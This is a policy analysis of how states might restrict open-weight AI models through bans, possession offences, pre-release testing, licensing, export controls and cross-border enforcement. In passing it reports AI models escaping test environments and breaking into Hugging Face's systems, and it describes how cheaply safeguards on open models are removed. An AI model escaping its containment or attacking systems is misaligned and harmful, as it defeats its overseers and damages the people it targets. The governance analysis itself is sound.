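Demand for these models and political opposition to restrictions were probably bigger obstacles than enforcement. Many American companies use the models because they are cheap and good, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, campaigned against restrictions with a new association of small technology companies. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the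 leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". He later suggested that the government had less need to step in if those laboratories could use technical means to protect their models from copying.

### Is a ban impossible?

Many people in the dispute thought a ban on Chinese AI models would fail. Uko (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. The AI reporter Tony Peng argued that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad kept downloading them.

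MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng and disagrees. He notes that opponents of gun control also say outlaws will ignore a ban, yet countries that banned guns are much safer for it. Governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child abuse images without expecting perfect obedience. He wants to ban only the open models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that outlawing a dangerous model would drive it underground, where most ordinary companies and users would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards.

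The comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, though he is right that a law can be worth having even if some people break it. When the police seize a gun, there is one fewer, because nobody can replace it by copying another, as they could with a model. A gun's owner can also only hurt people nearby, so harm falls more or less in line with the number of guns. A person with a model that is good at breaking into computers can attack thousands of targets in any country. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

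Child abuse images are a closer comparison, because they are files too. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, and large internet companies help to remove them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds this material, still confirmed 311,610 reports of it in 2025, 7% more than the year before. These laws have not come close to removing the files, but hardly anyone would repeal them, because they keep casual users away and give the police a reason to act.

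MacCarthy also claims that bad actors would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on the servers of a company like Amazon, both of which an American ban could reach. This is more plausible for K3, which needs a lot of hardware, than for a model that fits on a desktop computer, and people can download weights by torrent instead of from a platform. He accepts that offshore companies and data centres are the main gap in a ban, and hopes that cooperation with China can close it.

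How much the ban helps depends on which danger it is meant to reduce. Ordinary users can do harm by accident. MacCarthy mentions researchers who reported that K3 had escaped from its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. If every user brings a small risk of accidental harm, cutting a million users to a thousand cuts the total risk a thousandfold. The same cut does almost nothing to stop one capable group from planning an attack, unless that group is among those who gave the model up.

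The users most likely to give up a banned model are those with something to lose. The House committees investigated Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. All three had used Chinese open-weight models for jobs such as answering customers and writing code. Companies like these sign contracts and undergo audits, so they would almost certainly obey a ban, as would the large American cloud companies that host models for others. Even the narrower limits in the two bills may deter businesses that sell to the government, as Zhou expects.

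A company can obey a recall order only if it knows which models it is running, and the House committees found that much American use is hard to track. They recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The Senate's draft defence bill tries to deal with disguised models by covering "derivative models", which include compressed, retrained, merged and distilled versions. An investigator with access to both sets of weights could probably recognise a compressed copy, but a distilled model may share no weights with the original, so proof would have to come from training records or an employee.

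A ban would do little to stop criminals, foreign intelligence services, or anyone in a country that has no ban. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Forbidding Korean companies to use DeepSeek would not have stopped the attacker, and it might have made things worse if the banks' own security teams had been testing their systems with similar tools. The FIREWALL Act has an exception for security research, and a wider ban would need one too.

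### Making possession a crime

A state can go further and punish people simply for having a model. Britain has passed such a law for AI tools made to generate child sexual abuse images, which were themselves illegal before the law, though the models were not. Offenders take an ordinary image model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results.

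Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates the offence for England and Wales, and the government plans for it to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland as well. It forbids two kinds of conduct:

- making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating CSA images, or in helping to create them;
- possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that somebody has made or adapted for that use.

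A "thing" includes a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of weights counts. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine, or both. Directors and managers can be guilty too if a company commits the offence with their consent or connivance. The law also covers British nationals and British companies acting abroad, but not a foreign developer in its own country.

People have a defence if they can prove that they received such a tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. Further defences cover crime prevention, the intelligence services and Ofcom, the regulator of online services. A hosting company commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out. A model hub that receives a notice from the police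 therefore has a strong reason to act on it.

The offence does not apply yet. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but under section 255 most of its provisions start only when a minister sets a date. A second group of provisions took effect on 29 June, but many of the new offences were not yet in force, according to Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a training course for lawyers. The official legislation website lists section 72 as not in force.

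Finding the models will be difficult. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes a border scan that takes about 15 seconds to check a phone or laptop against a database of known abuse images. The scan can find only files that the police have seen before, so it would miss a newly trained model. Most cases will probably start with something else, such as the images themselves or an attempt to sell the model. Sellers are easier to find because they have to advertise. The Internet Watch Foundation found one anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

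Even so, the law suits its target, because it covers only models that someone made or adapted to produce abuse images. Such a model has no legitimate use outside police work and safety testing, so banning it deprives the public of nothing useful, and anyone who sought one out will struggle to explain why. The law does not cover an ordinary image model merely because someone could misuse it. The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers".

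A general model like K3 is much harder to cover with such a law. Almost everyone who has it wants it for coding, research or customer service, so possession does not show criminal intent. If Parliament banned K3 by name, people could keep a retrained version under another name and say, often truthfully, that they did not know where it came from. If it banned every model above some level of hacking ability, ordinary users could not tell whether a download was banned, and a defence for people who had no reason to suspect that it was would excuse most of them. A narrower offence could punish anyone who adapts a general model for a criminal purpose, such as attacking banks, but K3 itself would stay in circulation, and the police would need evidence of the purpose before charging anyone.

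## Acting before weights are published

Before a developer uploads its weights, it normally holds every copy, so a state that can punish the developer can restrict them all with one order. A day after the upload, the same order would apply only to the developer's own download page. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, based its advice on this difference in a July 2024 report on open-weight models. The report found that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model, because it may be impossible to remove afterwards.

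Before weights are published, a state can test the model, ask for a release in stages, require a licence to publish, put the weights under export control, or get the developer to build in safeguards that still work after publication.

### Testing a model first

American officials test models before release only if the developer agrees. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. In practice, it has become hard for a large laboratory to refuse. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and waited until July for clearance to launch it widely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concludes that government approval is now an established practice. Hashim and colleagues report that a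 White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The voluntary review reportedly leaves out American open-weight models, which is odd because their release can't be undone. If the reviewers had been wrong about GPT-5.6, OpenAI could have switched it off.

The EU does not require approval before publication either, but its officials should get a warning. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold for presumed systemic risk, currently 10^25 training operations. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Above the threshold, a free licence no longer exempts a provider from any of its duties. It is less clear whether the Commission could then stop the upload, because a company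 that has not yet put anything on the market could argue that it isn't a provider.

The reviewers also have to test open models with their safeguards removed, because a test of the model as the developer ships it reveals little about what criminals will have a week later. Some safeguards on open models take only minutes to remove, as MacCarthy acknowledges in Tech Policy Press. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose safeguards had been removed a question about making a dangerous virus, and it answered.

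Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI dealt with this by retraining a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and the company published gpt-oss. This kind of test requires specialist staff, computing time and some weeks of delay. Its weakness is that the testers stop after a few weeks, whereas the public has the file for years and will have better retraining methods and software to connect it to.

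### Releasing in stages

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, so outside researchers waited nine months for the full model. By August, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained their own full-size copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

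Today a developer is more likely to host a model first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. While the model is hosted, the developer can watch for misuse, fix the problems it finds and cancel the upload if something goes badly wrong. It also earns money while it waits, so this is probably the cheapest of the five options. But Moonshot waited less than two weeks, and a hosted trial mostly shows how people behave when the provider is logging their requests. NTIA described a stricter version in which the public only ever gets hosted access and only approved researchers get the weights.

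No American or European law sets a minimum length for the hosted stage. The developer chooses the length, usually taking into account when it expects rivals to publish.

### Requiring a licence to publish

The three proposals in Congress would replace the developer's consent with a legal power to block a release. The SAFE AI Act announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs does not mention weights, but the draft would require tests under government-set safety standards before any external deployment, and posting a model for anyone to download is external deployment. The MONITOR Act would license releases, which on an ordinary reading would include the release of weights.

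The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and audits. Its July text, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will contribute to one of several kinds of disaster. To qualify, the disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. If publication counts as deployment, a developer would have to consider what strangers might do with downloaded copies. Large developers would also have to publish a framework explaining how they decide on deployment and protect their weights from theft.

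An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying the largest models, including by open-source release, unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update.

Opponents say that rules like these would end open release even where they don't forbid it. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that AI bills too often assume one company that makes a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example, because a developer cannot keep the ability to shut down copies it has given away. Liability could have the same effect less visibly. The SAFE AI draft would make developers answer for unintended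 actions that their models take against third parties. A company that hosts its model can limit its liability by monitoring and correcting the model. A company that publishes the weights would be exposed to liability for every copy for as long as anyone ran one, and might struggle to find an insurer.

Careful drafting can remove some of these problems. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut models down, but its final text limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. Slater reports that open-source developers also won changes to more recent California bills, and that the legislature kept its safety aims. Winning these changes took technical and legal expertise that volunteer projects often lack.

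A licensing office would also have to decide which models need a licence, and size is a poor guide. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models with at least tens of billions of weights. NTIA pointed out that the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 soon beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests. A threshold based on measured abilities would last longer, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether the rule applied to it. NTIA warned that licensing would impose "substantial burdens" on open models and should require significant evidence of risk.

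### Export control and the exclusion for published material

American export controls have a large gap for published weights. The letter that took Fable 5 offline was an export control, and weights are much closer to an ordinary controlled technology than a chatbot's answers are. But under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, technology or software counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further, for example from an open website. The regulations do not cover published material, so scientists can print a paper or post a program without asking the Commerce Department first.

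A developer needs an export licence to send controlled weights privately to one customer in Germany, but not to publish the same file for everyone, including the Chinese army. Some model licences restrict redistribution, and a lawyer might argue that those models are not fully published, but no court appears to have ruled on this.

The Biden administration kept the exclusion when it wrote the first general control on weights, in January 2025. The Framework for AI Diffusion required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models to much of the world, if the developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train them. It did not apply to published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since people could already download the more powerful model. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The rule never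 took full effect, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

Commerce could narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations, as it has done for other files. It still controls some published encryption software, and since 2020 it has required licences for posting files that let a 3D printer or machine tool produce a gun. Those gun files still circulate online, often from foreign sites. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be just as easy to get around and would reduce American innovation and influence. That seems right for models already released. An American developer that has not yet uploaded its weights would probably comply with a licence requirement, because it has as much to lose as Anthropic had in June.

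Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls are useful after a model's weights are published only if they target the right chokepoints.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Publishing a model's weights would be much less risky if the model could not easily be trained to do harm. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a little further training makes it accessible again. Several teams have tried to make refusals harder to undo, but Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested two of the best-known methods and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them.

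In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of biological threats out of models from the start. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. For some models, they first removed documents about dangerous biology, using a list of terms to find suspect documents and a small AI classifier to judge them. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing required. The filtered models did far worse than the others on tests about biological threats but just as well on unrelated tests.

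The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards.

This is the most encouraging result so far, though the attack was small by a government's standards. It used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, it would take less than a day on one high-end data-centre chip. A determined laboratory could use thousands of times as much computing power, if it could find enough suitable text. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Question-and-answer tests on fairly small models only approximate how much a frontier model would help a real attacker.

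Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model without a narrow set of facts about pathogens would still be useful to nearly everyone, although some legitimate biologists would miss them. Skill at breaking into software comes from skill at reading and writing it, which is what most customers are paying for.

Only the developer can filter the training data, and it must do so before training, because adding the safeguard later means training the model again from the start. A state could make filtering a condition of a licence to publish. The European Commission might also seek filtering as a way to reduce systemic risk.

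### Beijing's decision

American and European officials cannot use any of these powers over most of the models that worry them. Only the origin state, where the developer is based, can reliably order the developer not to upload the weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models of September, and all four are Chinese.

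In June and early July 2026, China's commerce ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Two of the report's three sources said the proposed limits covered both closed and more open models. The officials also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who may invest in Chinese start-ups. They had not settled the scope of the limits, which might apply only to future models.

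In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in a summary published by an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only inside China. Beijing could build on its existing export controls. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

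In late July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open weights. Three days later Moonshot, which Reuters had not named among the companies at the talks, published K3. Z.ai, which had attended, was offering a new open-weight model by September. In early December the best downloadable model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Beijing imposed limits after the summer, they did not stop these releases. It may have privately told companies to hold back stronger models, but outsiders could not easily find that out.

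China's reasons for acting might differ from a Western regulator's. According to Reuters, officials wanted to keep valuable technology at home and feared that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese systems. A rule written for those purposes might keep a highly capable but harmless coding model in the country while letting a more dangerous one out. It would also hurt China commercially, because free weights have won its companies users all over the world. Still, a Chinese order before publication could stop a model's weights from spreading, which no American ban on K3 could have done afterwards. Any agreement between the two governments on testing models before release would therefore benefit both governments considerably.

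### What restriction costs

In 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to gather evidence, set thresholds for particular risks and be ready to act when a model crossed one. It also thought a ban at that stage would cut off the research needed to decide whether a ban was wise.

Two years later, when K3 was already online as a hosted service, industry argued against restriction in a letter that Nvidia's chief executive shared on 24 July 2026. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft and Meta. OpenAI and Google soon joined, and by September more than 250 organisations had signed. The signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and that defenders need the same tools as attackers. They asked for targeted measures against real risks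 and warned against "premature restrictions".

The signatories had just seen a strong example of the point about defenders. Earlier that month, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. ComplexDiscovery reports that Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model to help contain the attack, because leading closed models couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and refused to process the evidence.

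Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Both sides therefore opposed a blanket ban (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). But Amodei doubted that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. Masnick (2026) replied that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Anthropic sells access to a closed model, so, like Nvidia, it has money at stake.

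The main argument for restriction is that nobody can reverse a release. If a government wrongly delays a harmless model, users lose some months of it, but the government can't correct the mistake of allowing a model that makes a mass killing much easier. Buytaert (2026) firmly supports open weights but accepts this argument in *Responsibility follows control*. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually.

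His second condition is harder for the United States to meet than it may look. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the best public closed models, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind. Blocking a model like Ergo would keep very little from an attacker, who could download the better Chinese model. Another article in Just Security warns that it would also push honest users towards Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, arguing that Chinese laboratories have become the world's default source.

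The case for an American restriction is much stronger when the model is more capable than any model people can already download. Even then, the restriction mostly delays access until another developer publishes an equivalent.

### The open-weight lag

How much time it buys depends on the open-weight lag, the interval between a capability appearing in the best closed models and in downloadable ones. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway" and told the government to measure it. Recent estimates differ because they measure different things:

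| Who measured | When | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, cited by Hedlin | July 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

An official worried about hacking should probably plan on the cyber figures, though they may not hold. Actual events fit them reasonably well. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, and by September, about five months later, Z.ai's open model had reached a comparable level at building attack tools. In June, CEPS's pessimistic scenario was that an open model would match Mythos within 18 months. For this one ability, at least, that happened about three months after the forecast.

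All these estimates count from the date the closed model became public. Laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released, so a government that learned of a new ability before the model's release would have longer to prepare.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University proposes that governments treat the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability as their main opportunity to make society less vulnerable. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so trying to stop it from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls over ever more people.

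Whether a few months are enough depends on what has to be done. Suppose a closed model that can find a new class of software flaw appears on 1 April, and an open model with the same ability follows six months later. If testers need one month to understand the ability and software makers need two more to write the repairs, users have three months to install them before the open model arrives on 1 October. If the lag were only three months, the repairs would be ready on the day the open model arrived, and users would have no time to install them beforehand.

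Well-run organisations can install a repair quickly. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency has generally given federal departments two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws that attackers are already using. Other organisations take far longer. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and a federal review board later concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade. Hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off.

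A security team could use part of the buffer to set up a capable open model on its own machines, instead of relying on a hosted one that may refuse to analyse attack code. That takes days or weeks. Biological defences take much longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, were not authorised in Western countries until about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. A six-month buffer would be long enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but work on a vaccine against a new biological danger would have to be well under way before the buffer began.

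The buffer also helps only those who know that it has started. Project Glasswing gave its first members a head start of months, but they were mostly large companies, and CEPS objects that the buffer is of little use if it helps only organisations that could already afford good defences. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking to join, and CEPS points out that the June shutdown showed Washington could end such access overnight, without any European say. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber abilities itself, so that European hospitals and utilities don't have to wait for an American company to decide who counts as a defender.

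## Developers outside the jurisdiction

A state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) extends much further beyond its borders than its power to carry them out (enforcement jurisdiction). In a 1927 case about a collision between a French ship and a Turkish one, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but may not use their power on another state's territory without permission. Officials in Brussels can therefore fine a laboratory in Hangzhou, but they can't send bailiffs to collect the money or inspectors to look at the servers without China's permission.

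### The AI Act's reach abroad

The AI Act covers foreign providers that place models on the EU market, and it also covers foreign AI systems if people use their output in the EU. Legislators added the second rule partly to stop companies from sending data abroad for processing and bringing back the results. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that a single AI-generated item made in India and shared on European social media could in theory bring the AI system's provider under the Act. The European Commission has said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough, but the firm finds it unclear how a provider would prove that.

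Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer places a model on the EU market by uploading its weights to a public hub or by offering it through an API or a chatbot. A Beijing company that posts its weights on Hugging Face has therefore legally entered the EU market, even if it employs no one there.

Article 54 requires a non-EU provider to appoint its authorised representative before it places a model on the market. The representative must:

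- check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met its other duties;
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model's release;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, whatever it needs to judge compliance;
- cooperate with the AI Office in any action concerning the model.

The AI Office may deal with the representative in addition to or instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. Slaughter and May note that the role involves more than receiving mail. But the representative normally has no control over the weights or the servers, and Article 101 provides for fines on providers without mentioning their representatives.

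Many open-weight developers don't need a representative. Article 54 exempts models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses a systemic risk. These providers are also exempt from most documentation duties, although they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly in its guidelines. A licence that requires very large users to negotiate separate terms does not qualify, so some newer Chinese licences probably fall outside the exemption.

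The exemption can cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed European regulators in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it reported uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission could still designate such a model on other grounds, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says include its number of weights, training data and registered users. Until it did, the developer could rely on the exemption. R1 also came out before August 2025, so its provider has until August 2027 to comply. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to work out the timetable separately for each model.

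A provider that fails to appoint a required representative breaks the Act, and the Commission can fine it. But the Commission then has to send its letters to the company's home country. A Chinese provider might reply that it isn't allowed to answer, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval.

Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider. The Commission can then act against that company, but only over its own copies of the model.

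### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mätzler founded Prighter, a Vienna firm that represents foreign AI providers in the EU.) Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, including how they prevent theft of their models. More than 30 companies had received questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that can lead to a fine (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

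Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. She did not name them, but some were probably Chinese. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had just searched for these summaries and found 39, only one of which came from a Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here!*, 2026). It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models. American companies had gaps too, and AIAL found no summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

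The AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. In public, though, the Commission has focused its pressure on American companies. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents, that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By early December there had been no public report of a fine or restriction against a Chinese provider under the AI Act.

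Four months is not long, and the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Some of the hesitation may also come from European demand for Chinese models. They are cheap, and a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to worry that Washington will cut off its access, as happened with Fable 5. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026). Even EU agencies are evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, Ofonagoro reports in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). An order against one of these developers would therefore be awkward for European users, including some in the EU's own institutions.

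### DeepSeek and the privacy regulators

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, data protection regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany each took a different approach to the developer, which had no local office. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) covers all three cases.

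Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found that the app was gone but the website still worked, and existing users could still use the service. On 30 January, the Garante ordered two DeepSeek companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Its grounds under the GDPR included an inadequate privacy notice and insecure storage in China.

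DeepSeek had therefore withdrawn the app before the ban. The ban also covered the website and existing users, but the Garante had no control over the servers. The ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition authority, which closed a case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can generate false information.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got much further without a ban. It emailed DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and the company admitted it had neglected Korean privacy law when it launched worldwide. The regulator found that DeepSeek was sending prompts without users' consent to a company owned by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads at the regulator's request, but existing users kept access. Over the next two months it appointed a local representative,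 let users keep their prompts out of training, added an age check and stopped the transfers to the ByteDance company. The regulator issued formal recommendations on 24 April, which became binding when DeepSeek accepted them, and the app returned on 28 April.

In Germany, the Berlin data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek on 6 May to remove its app voluntarily, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms must consider such notices but do not have to agree with them. Apple and Google left the app up, and it was still in their German stores in January 2026.

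The two companies had a respectable reason to refuse. Christakis argues that the commissioner may have relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. The rules on transfers apply when one organisation sends personal data to another abroad, but DeepSeek collected the data directly from its users. DeepSeek still had to protect the data and explain what it did with them, but a breach of those duties would have been grounds for a different complaint.

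Christakis and Raj attribute Korea's success, where Italy and Berlin failed, mainly to the Korean regulator's leverage. It had previously ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data, so DeepSeek had reason to take it seriously, and Korea may have mattered more to the company than any one European country. They also acknowledge that DeepSeek was a start-up with fewer than 200 employees, facing a dozen regulators at once. The regulators' demands probably mattered too. DeepSeek could satisfy Korea with a better privacy policy and some changes to its software, but Berlin wanted protection equivalent to European law for data stored in China, which a Chinese company can hardly guarantee when the Chinese government has wide rights of access.

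A Greek case supports this explanation. On 21 May 2025 Greece's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative under the GDPR. Within a week DeepSeek had named Prighter, and the authority closed the case the next day. DeepSeek had still not appointed a representative after Luxembourg's regulator complained in February, so the order clearly helped. But appointing a representative is cheap, and it did not end the Italian ban or settle the German dispute.

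None of these orders applied to the weights. Running R1 on a private machine sends no personal data to China, so it avoids the problem that most worried the Garante. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to US government figures cited by Christakis and Raj. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market at 89% in China and 43% in Russia, but it stayed low in Europe and North America, which Christakis and Raj attribute partly to regulatory pressure. They are probably right, though many Western governments and employers had also banned the app from work devices, and Western users had good alternatives.

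### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Regulators in five European countries have also imposed large fines on Clearview AI, a New York company with nothing in Europe to seize. Clearview has copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-search service, which it sells mainly to police. The regulators fined it for processing their residents' faces without a legal basis.

| Country | Date | Fine | Later developments |
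|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled it in 2023; a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No reported payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

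Five regulators have fined Clearview a total of more than €100 million, and none has reported receiving any of the money. Clearview said it had no customers or place of business in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR, and called the Dutch decision "unenforceable".

In practice, Clearview was largely right about that. A European regulator would need an American court to collect the money, and most US states follow a model law on foreign judgments that excludes fines and penalties. Americans who sued Clearview at home did better. In March 2025 a federal judge in Illinois approved a settlement that gave people in the database a 23% stake, which was then worth about $52 million.

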